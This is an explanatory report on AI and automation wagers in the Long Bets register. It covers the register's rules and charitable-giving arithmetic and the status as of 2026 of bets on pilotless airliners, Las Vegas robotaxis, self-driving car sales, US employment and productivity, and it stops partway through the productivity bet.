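# AI and Automation Bets on Long Bets, 2002 to 2026

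## How a Long Bet works and what it rewards

Long Bets is a public register of predictions and wagers whose winnings go to charity. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started it in 2002. Brand had founded the Well, an early online community, and Kelly was editor at large of Wired magazine. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that has promoted long-term thinking since 1996, runs the register. According to Business Insider, two grants from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos paid for the launch.

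*Wanna Bet?*, the May 2002 Wired feature by Baer, Baker and colleagues that introduced the project, argued that forecasters mostly risk nothing, because nobody goes back to check their forecasts, and that people remember the few that came true because the forecasters want the credit. Brand and Kelly hoped that money and a permanent record would "raise the quality of our collective foresight". They also hoped to learn, once enough entries had ended, what sorts of things people can forecast and what sorts of people are good at it. Kelly had already made such a bet in 1995, when he staked $1,000 against Kirkpatrick Sale, a self-described neo-Luddite who expected civilization to collapse by 2020. He found that betting in public made both men refine their beliefs.

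In the best-known AI entry, which dates from the first batch, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, $10,000 a side that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. This report covers the other entries on AI and automation, which concern pilotless planes, driverless cars, jobs, productivity, robots and conscious machines.

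### From prediction to bet

Every entry starts as a prediction, and most stay that way. *The Rules of Long Bets* requires a prediction to be about something of social or scientific importance and to have a date at least two years off. The predictor must also argue in writing why the subject matters and why the prediction will come true. If the Long Now Foundation accepts the entry, it charges $50 and publishes the entry permanently under the predictor's real name. At this stage the predictor has no opponent and risks only the fee and some reputation.

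A prediction becomes a bet when a challenger offers a counterargument and the predictor accepts the challenge. They agree on equal stakes of at least $200 each, with no upper limit, and each names a charity. Once Long Now approves the bet, both pay immediately, with the predictor paying $50 less because of the earlier fee. Legally, the money is a donation to Long Now and is tax-deductible immediately. The winner receives none of it because private gambling is illegal in the United States.

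Long Now puts the stakes into its Farsight Fund, which is invested in a mutual fund. It keeps half of the growth to run the service. The other half stays with the stakes and goes to the winner's charity when the bet ends. The rules page is undated, but its description of the fund matches the wording critics quoted in 2017, so the terms seem not to have changed since then.

When the date arrives, the bettors settle the bet themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Long Now decides only if they disagree or one of them has died. The rules require one side to win outright.

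The outcome of a bet therefore depends heavily on its wording, as a small bet about the Long Bets website shows. In Keith and Haughey (2011), Jeremy Keith predicted that the web address of his own prediction would no longer be available in eleven years. The word "available" is ambiguous, so the detailed terms set a single day, February 22, 2022, specify a sentence that the page must still contain, and allow for the possibility that the address redirects to a new one. The entry lists the stakes as $1,000, which is the total that goes to the winner's charity. Wired in 2002 instead printed what each side put up, so accounts of the same bet can differ by a factor of two.

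### What equal stakes leave out

Long Now requires even odds. It says that odds-making is for gamblers and that a plain win or loss forces people to write clear terms. The stakes therefore reveal very little about how confident the bettors are. Someone who thinks a statement is 55% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely can make the same bet for the same sum, and a reader of the register can tell them apart only by the tone of their arguments.

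Both sides' private estimates of their chances are known for the register's largest wager. In 2008 the investor Warren Buffett bet Protégé Partners, a hedge-fund firm, that a low-cost fund tracking the S&P 500 share index would do better over ten years than a selection of hedge funds. Kevin Kelly reported in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) that Buffett put his own chance of winning at 60%, while Protégé put its chance at 85%. Those add up to 145%, so at least one side was too confident. Both put up the same money despite their different levels of confidence. People remarked at the time that Protégé also got a good deal of publicity from the bet, and publicity could tempt a bettor to take a side they thought slightly more likely to lose than win.

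Even odds also keep some real disagreements out of the register. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* (2017), gives the case of a predictor who thinks something 60% likely and a reader who thinks it certain. Both put the chance above 50%, so neither will bet against it. Similarly, if one person gives a dramatic event a 20% chance and another gives it 1%, neither will back it at even odds, though they could bet at ten-to-one or twenty-to-one.

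A commenter on Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) proposed getting around this by combining the event with a lottery. The predictor wins if the event happens, or if the last two digits of the Dow Jones share index on some day fall between 0 and 45, which happens about 46% of the time. By their own estimates, a predictor who gives the event a 20% chance now has a 57% chance of winning, and an opponent who gives it 1% has about a 53% chance, so both should accept. Long Now seems very unlikely to approve an entry worded like that, since it insists on subjects of importance.

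### Whether a long bet can pay as charity

Since the winnings go to charity, one can ask whether betting is a good way to give. Branwen compares two uses of the same money. A donor can keep a sum b in a stock index fund for t years, at an assumed 7% a year, and then give away b × 1.07^t. Or the donor can stake b on Long Bets. With probability p the donor wins, and the chosen charity gets both stakes plus the growth that Long Now leaves in the fund, which Branwen guesses at 3% a year. That comes to 2b × 1.03^t. With probability 1 − p the donor loses and the chosen charity gets nothing. The bet is the better gift only if

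2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t, or in other words p > ½ × (1.07/1.03)^t.

The sum b drops out, so the size of the bet makes no difference. The ½ is the ordinary threshold for an even-money bet. The rest is the cost of leaving money in a slower-growing fund, which compounds at a little under 4% a year.

An 8-year bet, such as one on driverless cars in Las Vegas, beats investing only if the donor is more than about 68% sure of winning. A donor who is only 60% sure would do better to invest the money instead. A 28-year bet, such as the one between Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt on pilotless airliners, would require a probability of 1.45, which is impossible. Even if the donor were certain to win, a $1,000 stake would bring the charity about $4,580 after 28 years, compared with $6,650 from the index fund. On these assumptions, no bet longer than a little over 18 years can beat the index fund.

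That limit depends heavily on the 3%, which is a guess. Branwen asked Long Now for the fund's performance, but Long Now promised only a public review at the end of 2017. Kaufman assumed more favorably that the fund earns the same 7% as the stock market and Long Now then takes half of the growth. The winner's charity then receives b × (1 + 1.07^t), and the break-even chance is 1.07^t / (1 + 1.07^t), which is always below 1.

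| Length of bet | Break-even chance, Branwen (3% in the fund) | Break-even chance, Kaufman (7%, half the growth kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 8 years | 68% | 63% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 18 years | 99% | 77% |
| 28 years | impossible | 87% |

The strong claim, that the longest bets cannot pay, therefore depends on the fund's returns. At 28 years, a donor certain of winning comes out ahead if the charity's share of the fund grows by more than about 4.4% a year. The weaker claim, that longer bets require more certainty, holds under both assumptions. In an earlier post, *Long Term Bets* (2019), Kaufman expressed the cost as a fee. On a 30-year bet at the minimum stakes, with 2% inflation and 4% real growth, Long Now's half of the growth amounts to a fee of 41%, or $165 out of the $400. Kaufman remarked that this was a strange fee structure for a foundation that exists to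 promote long-term thinking.

Both calculations treat a loss as worth nothing, which understates its value because the money still goes to a charity, though one chosen by someone else. A commenter on Kaufman's second post made this objection, and Kaufman agreed that it often holds, though less so for donors who think the other side's charity does very little good.

The more basic objection came from the programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software, in a comment on the same post. The programmer accepted the arithmetic "as far as it goes" but said it missed the point, because nobody makes a Long Bet to get more money to a charity. Buffett's stake was trivial to him, but his bet was a clear public test of two opposed views about investing, and it stayed in the news on and off for ten years. Most bettors presumably like Long Now and see its share of the growth as one more donation. An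 ordinary charitable fund also would not judge a bet, or look after $1,000 for the 148 years that the longest one has to run.

Buffett's own numbers support this. At 60% confidence over ten years, the bet falls short of break-even in both columns of the table, so by his own estimate it would have been a poor way to give if the money had gone into the usual fund. (Branwen notes that Buffett did not let Long Now hold the money, and instead put it into Treasury bonds and later into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.) Keith, in the bet about the web address, went further and wrote that he "would love to be proven wrong", which is not what someone trying to maximize a donation would want.

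If the programmer is right about motives, we can learn even less from the stakes than the arithmetic suggested. A bettor who wants a public record and regards the money as a gift either way risks little except reputation, though for some of these people reputation is worth far more than $1,000. The useful parts of an entry would then be its terms and arguments, and the dollar figure would add almost nothing.

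### How few people bet

Branwen replied to the programmer, also in the comments under Kaufman's post, that the site had failed by its own aims. Branwen estimated that it had about $40,000 at stake in 2019, after 17 years, and said that political commentators cited commercial betting markets far more often than the site. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because Long Now had never made the site a priority.

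On February 25, 2017, Branwen found 29 bets on the register, 9 finished and 20 open, and about 207 outstanding predictions. Nine results are far too few to show which kinds of people forecast well, which was one of the hopes at the launch.

Branwen also judged the predictions whose dates had passed, doing so generously and leaving out the hardest cases. False ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. These are Branwen's own judgements, not rulings by Long Bets. Branwen also concluded that the predictors were badly overconfident, but this assumes that each of them thought the statement more likely than not. Some may have paid the $50 just to publicize an idea. Still, someone who had bet against every prediction would have won about three times in four, which is above the break-even rate for any bet of ten years or less.

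In practice nobody could have done that. Branwen identified about 41 open predictions that looked worth betting against and offered to bet, but few or none of the predictors accepted. They had paid to publish their predictions and were not obliged to bet on them. According to a complaint in the 2019 comments, Long Now also leaves a prediction up after its author has turned down a challenger, without noting the refusal. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from the register whether nobody disputed a prediction or its author refused to bet.

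Branwen blames the shortage of bets on even odds, poor returns and neglect of the website. An experiment among AI researchers suggests that money is not the only reason. In 2018 AI Magazine began a column, "The AI Bookie", which asked researchers for bets on the future of their field. Its editors were Chris Welty and Praveen Paritosh of Google and Kurt Bollacker, Long Now's digital research director. Contributors had to provide a statement, the side they took and a rationale of up to 500 words. The listed requirements did not include a cash stake, so poor returns could not have deterred anyone.

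Three years later, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker reported in *Betting on bets* (2021) that the idea had met with "universal approval" but produced almost no bets. They had published three: on whether voice interfaces would become standard, on autonomous weapons, and on whether machine learning would stop needing human labeling. They got all three through what they called arm-twisting in person, and one of the editors was a party to the first. The column had also printed ten predictions by Eric Horvitz for anyone to challenge, but nobody did.

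The editors' explanations concern careers more than money. A bet carries an even chance of being publicly wrong, which is unusual in a field that mostly publishes successes. It also takes time and brings less credit than a paper. Researchers are trained to test hypotheses, which is a different skill from finding a question on which two informed people disagree. To help, the editors offered five ready-made bets without taking sides, including that AI would reliably detect fake news by 2030 and that within three years very large models would prove too expensive for what they gained. Even these needed work, because somebody would have to define "reliable" and "too expensive". Welty and colleagues found that each bet they published took several months to draft, and that the drafting often changed what the two sides disagreed about.

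## Pilotless planes and driverless cars

One of the register's first bets began in 2002, when Craig Mundie, then chief technical officer of Microsoft, predicted that "by 2030, commercial passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes". Eric Schmidt, a pilot and then chief executive of Google, bet against it. Each put up $1,000, Mundie for a fund at the Fred Hutchinson cancer center and Schmidt for a children's charity called CHALK. The bet is still open.

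### The case for and against the pilot

Baer and colleagues printed both arguments. Mundie argued that planes could already take off, fly and land by themselves, with pilots there "only in case something untoward happens", and that the American military was already flying remotely controlled aircraft over Afghanistan. He thought the remaining problem was reliability. He expected computers to become about 4,000 times more powerful over the next 18 years, and thought five or ten years of hard work could make everyday systems as dependable as the triple-redundant computer of the moon flights. He also expected air traffic control to be fully computerized by then.

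The 4,000 comes from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a roughly steady rate. Doubling every 18 months for 18 years gives twelve doublings, or 2^12 = 4,096. But 18 years from 2002 is 2020, and the bet runs to 2030. At the same rate, 28 years would give 2^(28/1.5), or about 416,000, so Mundie understated the growth his assumption implied by a factor of about 100. To reach 4,000 by 2030, computing power needed to double only every 28 months. Perhaps Mundie was adding ten years of engineering to 18 years of hardware, though he did not say so.

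The slip hardly matters, because Mundie's argument depends mainly on his premise about dependable design, not on computing power. He gave no figures for that premise, and making a computer 4,000 times faster does not make it 4,000 times less likely to fail.

Schmidt agreed that the automation existed but predicted that in 2030 no licensed carrier would be able to fly without at least one pilot in the pilot's seat, supervising the whole flight. He argued that machines would not learn to handle emergencies such as an engine failure on takeoff, and that automated planes would have to share the approach with older planes flown by people, under controllers who often make last-minute changes by voice. He also expected certification to take at least 50 years, until 2052 at the earliest, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, moves so slowly.

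This claim is much stronger than Schmidt needs. He wins even if pilotless passenger flights exist in 2030, as long as they are not routine.

### How Schmidt's reasons look in 2026

They look good on airliners. Ambrosi (2024), the president of the largest airline pilots' union, complained that manufacturers want to end the rule requiring two pilots on commercial flights and think this is a matter of time. Ambrosi has an interest in keeping the rule, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which doesn't, concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show that one pilot alone at the controls during cruise is as safe as two.

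Forecasts of airliners with one pilot or none have long been premature. Bouchard and Baggioni (2017) thought passengers might see single-pilot planes within three to five years, or by 2022. In Ask the Pilot's *Two Pilots, One Pilot, No Pilots* (2023), an airline pilot recalled appearing on television fourteen years earlier with an aeronautics professor who expected pilotless commercial planes within ten years. A single-pilot airliner would not help Mundie, because Schmidt insisted on only one pilot.

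Schmidt was too pessimistic about emergencies in general. Since 2020, some small planes have carried Garmin's Autoland, a system that takes over if the pilot collapses, chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan over the radio in a synthetic voice and lands. It can handle the loss of the pilot but not the engine failure Schmidt had in mind. It avoids the air traffic control problem he raised by declaring an emergency, so that controllers clear other aircraft out of its way. Scheduled flights into busy airports can't routinely declare emergencies, and controllers there still give most instructions by voice.

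Software that learns its behavior from data is hard to certify, a problem neither man mentioned. Regulators want to know why a system behaves as it does, and engineers often can't explain this for such software. Digital Trends quoted an Airbus executive, Vittadini, calling the explainability of AI "a real challenge" for certifying products.

Pilotless freighters ought to be easier to introduce, since they carry no passengers who need reassuring. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said in 2011 that pilotless airliners would come and that they would appear first as freighters, probably over water, according to Uniting Aviation's *The future of flight* (2018). In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine plane that carriers use for parcels, with nobody aboard. This is still far from flying a wide-body freighter without a pilot, and further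 from a pilotless passenger service.

The other obstacle, though a smaller one than the aircraft themselves, is passengers' reluctance to board. Nusca (2017) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that pilotless planes could save airlines up to $35 billion a year, including $31 billion in pilots' pay. But in a UBS survey, 54% of respondents said they would refuse to board one, and only 17% said they would be happy to. Answers about a product nobody has tried are weak evidence of how people would behave, and people in a number of American cities now ride in driverless taxis. If pilotless planes existed and fares were lower, the 54% would probably shrink.

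### Whether an air taxi would count

Mundie's best remaining chance is a small electric aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot on board, which neither argument mentions. EHang, a company in Guangzhou, makes a two-seat model, the EH216-S, that staff monitor from the ground. China's aviation regulator certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 it licensed two operators to sell flights, in Guangzhou and Hefei.

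Those licenses contradict what Schmidt wrote in 2002. A licensed carrier may now fly paying passengers without a pilot on board, and a regulator allowed this in 23 years instead of 50, though it was not the FAA. But the bet depends on Mundie's statement, not on Schmidt's reasons for doubting it. The statement specifies no country or minimum aircraft size, which helps Mundie. However, it does say "planes", and the EH216-S has sixteen propellers and no wings, so most people would call it a large drone or an unusual helicopter. The dispute would be harder to settle if someone started a pilotless service with a winged air taxi.

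The "routinely" requirement is harder to meet. The statement is about what commercial passengers do, so the natural reading is that flying without a pilot has become an ordinary experience for them, not just that a company runs a pilotless sightseeing flight every half hour. In 2002 both men were arguing about runways, control towers and airline certification, which also suggests they had airliners in mind. If they can't agree in 2030, Long Now will have to decide, and Schmidt should win unless pilotless air taxis spread very fast in the next three years.

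The forecasting site Metaculus copied several Long Bets statements into its own questions, including the one in this bet. In late 2025, 87 forecasters on its *Longbets series* (2020) gave Mundie a 2.5% chance of winning. On the play-money site Manifold, traders gave a 69% chance to a looser question, *Will Artificial Intelligence pilot an aircraft with human passengers completely autonomously* before 2030. That market requires only one documented flight, and a prototype counts. So forecasters expect a pilotless passenger flight before 2030 but think regular flights are unlikely by then.

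### Driverless cars in Las Vegas

The register's second bet about vehicles, made in 2016, covered a much shorter period. It predicted that driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024. Under its terms, trips "may be point to point outside of the city center", and passengers would not need to take the controls.

Gwern Branwen's 2017 list of entries includes the bet among those accepted, but omits the parties and the stakes. Those details and Long Bets' ruling have not been established. Metaculus had its own version, which Barnett (2020) posted in *Longbets series*. By the end, 126 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and Metaculus resolved it No on February 18, 2025, almost nine months after the deadline.

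Long Bets did not make that ruling, but it is easy to see why Metaculus did. The predictor needed a car with no driver that the public could ride in, and in the spring of 2024 two companies in Las Vegas each had half of that. Motional, which Hyundai controls, carried members of the public, who could get a ride through Uber or Lyft until the company paused the service in mid-2024, according to a law firm's guide, Halo Attorneys' *Self-Driving Cars in Las Vegas, Nevada*. But TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) reports that those cars had safety monitors who could take control at any moment. Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, had run cars with no driver on public roads there since June 2023, but had no service open to the public. Even in October 2024, Slashdot's *Zoox Custom Robotaxis Are Finally Coming To San Francisco, Las Vegas* (2024) relayed an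 announcement that Zoox would start with rides for its own employees.

The predictor could still have argued that Motional's rides qualified. Under the terms, no *passenger* may have to take over, and a ride with a paid company monitor in the front seat meets that condition if it is read literally. The argument is weak and depends on the judge giving little weight to the word "driverless", but whoever drafted the bet in 2016 could have ruled it out with four or five extra words.

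The technology was ready by the deadline, but in other cities. Fortune (2024) reported two days later that Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was providing 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles. The predictor would easily have won a bet on "an American city" but lost because the bet specified Las Vegas.

### How late Las Vegas was

Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas on September 10, 2025, fifteen and a half months after the deadline. It is doubtful whether that service would have met the terms. Molla's *Tesla gets permit to test autonomous cars in Nevada* describes the rides as free and running from several locations along the Strip. "Commercially available" normally implies a price, and a service limited to a few set places is not point to point.

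The Strip is a few miles south of downtown, and nearly all of it lies outside the city limits, in unincorporated Clark County. On a strict reading, Zoox therefore met the condition of being outside the city center but not that of being in Las Vegas, though no sensible judge would decide the bet on municipal boundaries. The word "may" is harder to interpret, since it could mean that trips outside the center had to be offered or only that they would count if they were.

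Zoox began charging for rides in August 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*). Waymo followed on September 14. Its service area covers the Strip up to Sahara Avenue and runs from the edge of Spring Valley to Winchester (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*), so it includes suburbs as well as casinos. Herger described the service as open to everyone from the first day, but the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that Waymo would start by invitation and open fully within one or two months (2026, *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市*). Waymo added the airport in October (McCarthy, 2026, *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*).

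Waymo's service is the first that plainly fits every part of the 2016 statement. The eight-year prediction was therefore off by about 15 months on a generous reading and by 27 or 28 months on a strict one. That is fairly good for a forecast of a new technology, but the predictor still loses the bet because Long Bets gives no credit for being close.

Motional returned to Uber in March 2026 with supervised rides. By then it had given the public more than 130,000 rides in all, according to Major (2026) in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*. Major, the company's chief executive, had promised in February, in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* (2026), that driverless rides would start later that year. They started on December 2, as Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. Uber customers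 in Las Vegas who request a ride may now get a Hyundai Ioniq 5 with nobody at the wheel, and can decline it.

Tesla offers driverless rides in Texas and Florida but not yet in Las Vegas, which its website lists among its next destinations. 商傳媒 reported that Nevada approved up to 8,000 robotaxis over twelve months in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla received 5,000 of these permits, Waymo 1,000, and Uber and its partners 1,000. Permits are a poor guide to how many robotaxis are on the road, and Tesla's large share mostly reflects what it asked for or hopes to build.

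Metaculus also opened a second version of the question, *Long bet rerun* (2024), with a deadline of May 28, 2029. Some time after the Zoox launch, its 26 forecasters still put the probability at 80%. They were probably unsure which service would satisfy the wording, or few of them had returned to update their forecasts. A one-in-five chance of no robotaxis in Las Vegas by 2029 seems implausibly high. Waymo's launch should push the forecast close to 100%.

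### Cars to buy

Robotaxis also complicate no. 656 on the register, a prediction from 2013. It said that no fully autonomous car, whether Google's or another company's, would be "marketed to the general public" by 2025. Nobody had accepted it when Branwen went through the register in 2017. (His list leaves out the predictors' names, for this entry and for the others below.)

If selling a ride counts as marketing a car, the prediction was false by 2020, when Waymo, which grew out of the Google car named in the prediction, opened its driverless taxis to the general public in part of Phoenix. If the public has to be able to buy the car, the prediction came true. The nearest thing on sale was a Mercedes with a system that let drivers take their eyes off the road in some conditions. Jones (2024) found 65 of them available in California in April 2024. The system is Level 3 on the scale of the engineering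 body SAE, which is not full autonomy because the driver has to take over when prompted. As late as December 2025, *Anyone want to buy a car that drives itself?* (Hawkins, 2025) described companies that wanted to sell driverless cars to individuals, including a newcomer called Tensor that said it would be the first to do so at scale.

The second reading seems better, because marketing a car to people means trying to sell it to them, and in 2013 that was how people ordinarily expected driverless cars to arrive. But Branwen may well have read it the other way. He gave no. 656 a 20% chance, which implies an 80% chance that someone would market a fully autonomous car by 2025. He gave only 70% to no. 622, which says that by 2032 people will be able to "purchase a mass produced car" that drives itself wherever they tell it to go. If both predictions are about buying cars, those numbers are hard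 to reconcile, because a car on sale by 2025 would very probably be in mass production seven years later. The numbers are consistent if rides count for no. 656 but not for no. 622. They may also just be quick guesses, which is how Branwen described them.

A private bet from the same period avoids this with a few explicit terms. Lee (2010) bet $500 that on a friend's daughter's 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a license would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, fall asleep and wake up in Philadelphia. The terms explicitly allow either a bought car or a taxi. They exclude prototypes, limited trials and cars that anyone guides "over the air". Robotaxi companies keep remote staff to help cars that get stuck, so the last exclusion could matter a good deal.

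No. 622 stays open until 2032, and its terms include "purchase" and "mass produced." Tesla began building the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, in July 2026, but the public can't buy one yet. The terms also don't require the car to drive without supervision. Tesla already sells cars that will drive to an address while the owner watches the road, so a lenient judge could call the prediction true today.

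### Bets that use the SAE levels

Naming an SAE level ought to prevent such arguments. A Level 4 car needs no human within set limits of place and conditions, while a Level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. One entry uses the scale to predict that Tesla will be the first company with a million Level 4 cars able to cover more than 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States, by January 1, 2037. The prediction fails if Tesla misses the deadline or a rival gets there first. The 90% requirement is very demanding, because today's robotaxis operate at Level 4 in parts of a few dozen cities at most. On Metaculus' *Long Bets series*, 45 forecasters gave the prediction a 74% chance in June 2026, but the figure had fallen to 56% by August. With so few forecasters, the 18-point drop may mean only that a few people changed their minds.

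The best-known bet on driverless cars is not on the Long Bets register. In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000 on whether Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in major American cities by January 1, 2030. Atwood, who is betting against, published the terms in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous, and several of those already have robotaxis. Carmack still hasn't won, because the bettors defined Level 5 as all driving "under all conditions", except in natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo has warned that severe weather could force it to suspend service in cities such as Denver, according to TechSpot. Carmack could therefore lose because of a few days of snow each winter, even if most people in those cities are using driverless taxis by then.

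### Apple and the remaining entries

A 2015 prediction was that, through the end of 2020, Apple would not make or sell cars and would not supply "components - hardware or software" to car manufacturers. The first part came true, and Apple has since given up on building a car. The second part was doubtful from the start because Apple had launched CarPlay in 2014. CarPlay puts the iPhone's software on a car's display, and carmakers build support for it into their vehicles. It is debatable whether this makes Apple a supplier of components, but the prediction would have been clearly right without that clause.

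The other car and aircraft entries in Gwern Branwen's list have less to do with automation. The outcomes below are judgements based on each entry's wording, not rulings.

| Prediction | Period | Branwen's estimate in 2017 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla will sell an electric car for under $30,000 | 2013–2015 | none | False |
| Apple will release an electric car (no. 678) | 2014–2024 | 15% | False |
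| Terrorists will destroy an airliner by hacking its software or an outside system (no. 615) | 2011–2021 | 5% | No known case |
| Personal aviation will at least triple land prices in Big Sur and other remote areas, beating the S&P 500 (no. 433) | 2008–2023 | 0% | False |
| One of the ten largest carmakers of 2015 will stop making combustion cars (no. 710) | 2016–2029 | 30% | Open |

No. 710 could come true by accident. One of the ten companies it lists, Fiat Chrysler, merged into Stellantis in 2021 and so, as a company, no longer makes cars of any kind. The predictor was surely thinking of a switch to electric motors, but the statement requires only that one of the ten stop.

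## Jobs and productivity

The bets about work are settled by official statistics, so the winner is usually clear, but it is much harder to tell how much automation had to do with the result.

Prediction no. 687 was that in June 2025 the US labor force participation rate would be above 60% and the unemployment rate below 7.5%. It was probably published between 2014 and 2016, judging by its number. It still had no challenger when Branwen compiled *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* in 2017, and he gave it a 50% chance. It is unclear who made the prediction or whether the argument for it was about automation. The thresholds would fit a reply to warnings about robots, but they would equally fit an expectation that the recovery from the 2008 recession would last.

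### What losing would have taken

The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 or older who are working or actively looking for work, as Longoria and Sabater (2025) explain. The unemployment rate is the share of that group, not of all adults, who have no job. Together they give the share of adults in work:

share in work = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

| | Participation | Unemployment | Adults in work |
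|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in no. 687 | 60% | 7.5% | 55.5% |
| June 2025 | 62.3% | 4.1% | 59.7% |
| June 2026 | 61.5% | 4.2% | 59.0% |

The 2025 figures from the official jobs report, cited in Calculated Risk (2025), are far from both of the prediction's thresholds. The difference between 59.7% and 55.5% amounts to more than eleven million people.

The prediction was less safe than it looks, because missing either threshold was enough for it to fail. The share of adults in work would have been 57.5% if participation had dropped to 60% with unemployment still at 4.1%, or 57.6% if unemployment had risen to 7.5% with participation still at 62.3%. Either way, a loss of about six million jobs would have made the prediction false. An ordinary bad recession can cause a loss that large without automation, as the pandemic did in April 2020, when unemployment was close to 15%.

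Metaculus resolved Barnett's copy of the statement as Yes. When the question closed in January 2024, its 32 forecasters gave it a 60% chance, which is oddly low because unemployment was below 4%. Few of them had probably returned to update their forecasts. There is no known ruling by Long Bets, which would have had no bet to rule on if nobody took the other side.

The United States did not have mass joblessness in June 2025, but this is weak evidence about AI because most companies had barely begun to use it. In March 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that about 6% of American companies were using generative AI, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

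The two rates also leave out a good deal. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, calculated that health care, social assistance, and state and local government accounted for 94% of the net new jobs in June 2025. The average spell of unemployment had lengthened from 21.8 to 23 weeks. A country could pass both tests while most other industries had stopped hiring. It could also pass while young people struggled to find a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment had fallen among workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. Neither rate measures wages. Ginn pointed out in *June Jobs Report & AI Socialism Revealed* that average weekly earnings rose 3.8% in the year to June 2026 while prices rose 4.2%.

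Ginn also explained that unemployment can look steady while fewer people work, because official figures don't count people who retire early or stop looking for work as unemployed. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of adults in work fell by 0.7 points, but unemployment rose by only 0.1. Much of the fall probably has nothing to do with AI. An economist quoted in Fortune (2026) said lower immigration leaves an older workforce and fewer immigrant men, who are especially likely to work.

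The same prediction with a later date would be riskier. Economists in a survey reported by Futurism expected labor force participation to fall to 59.3% by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly enough to do years of research in days. They gave that scenario a 14% chance, which already looks low.

### Unemployment in 2035

Bet no. 749, made in December 2017, is explicitly about AI and jobs. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, predicted that US unemployment would be under 8% in 2035. Calum Chace, who wrote *The Economic Singularity*, took the other side. ITIF (2017) gave the stake as $400, which is probably the total of two $200 minimum stakes. The money will go to the Davidson Institute if Atkinson wins and to the SENS Research Foundation if Chace does.

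Atkinson argued that AI and robots are no different from earlier waves of technology. If they raise productivity, people and companies will spend and invest the gains, creating jobs to replace those lost. In an earlier essay for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes figures on unemployment and labor force participation, Atkinson was confident that both would be much the same in 2040 as in 2016.

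Chace, in *A long bet*, replied that earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, while the new ones will do mental work "cheaper, better and faster than we can". He expected machines to become 128 times more powerful in ten years and about 8,000 times more powerful in twenty. As with Mundie's argument about planes, the multiplication doesn't help, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to eliminate a job. Chace's distinction between muscle and mind is the better argument. Displaced farm workers could move to factories and then to offices, but if machines can also do the new jobs created by the extra spending Atkinson describes, that spending won't bring people back to work.

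Chace conceded that the full effect was unlikely by 2035, and said only that it "should be appreciable". He also accepted a measure that could hide the effect he expects, because it does not count people who give up looking for work. But a recession in 2035 could win him the bet regardless of AI's effect.

Current forecasts suggest the bet will be close. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that overall employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. If the labor force stayed the same size, a 4% fall in employment would raise unemployment from 4.2% to almost exactly 8%. If half of the people who lost their jobs stopped looking for work, unemployment would be about 6.2%, and Atkinson would win comfortably. But Metaculus forecasters have also put long-term unemployment at about 6% in 2035, up from 1%. Adding today's short-term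 unemployment of about 3% gives 9%, and Chace would win. Even odds seem about right, which is unusual for a bet on this register.

Others have offered bets on jobs without using Long Bets. In early 2017 the economist Donald Boudreaux offered to bet $10,000 that the annual labor force participation rate would not fall below 58.1%, the lowest on record, in any of the next 20 years. Nobody accepted, and he repeated the offer on Cafe Hayek (2025), noting that people now fear AI as well as robots. Low participation need not mean that machines have taken jobs. The rate was below 60% for most of the 1950s and 1960s, mainly because far fewer women had paid work.

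### The bet on productivity

Atkinson's argument assumes that AI will raise productivity, and two economists have bet on whether productivity will grow quickly in the 2020s. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford predicted that productivity in private nonfarm business would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Robert Gordon of Northwestern, author of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, bet against him. The stakes are again $400, probably in total, and the blog irvingwb (2021) reported that the money will go to GiveWell charities.

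Productivity here means output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter for the "nonfarm business" sector, which excludes farms and general government. In its annual statistics, the bureau uses "private nonfarm business" for a slightly narrower sector. The bettors presumably meant the quarterly series, since the bet names quarters, and the difference is unlikely to matter unless the result is very close.

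Brynjolfsson argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, and that such technologies take time to raise productivity. Companies first have to redesign their processes, retrain people and develop new products. This work takes many hours but adds little to measured output, so measured productivity stagnates or even falls. Later, the investment starts to produce results and productivity rises quickly. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

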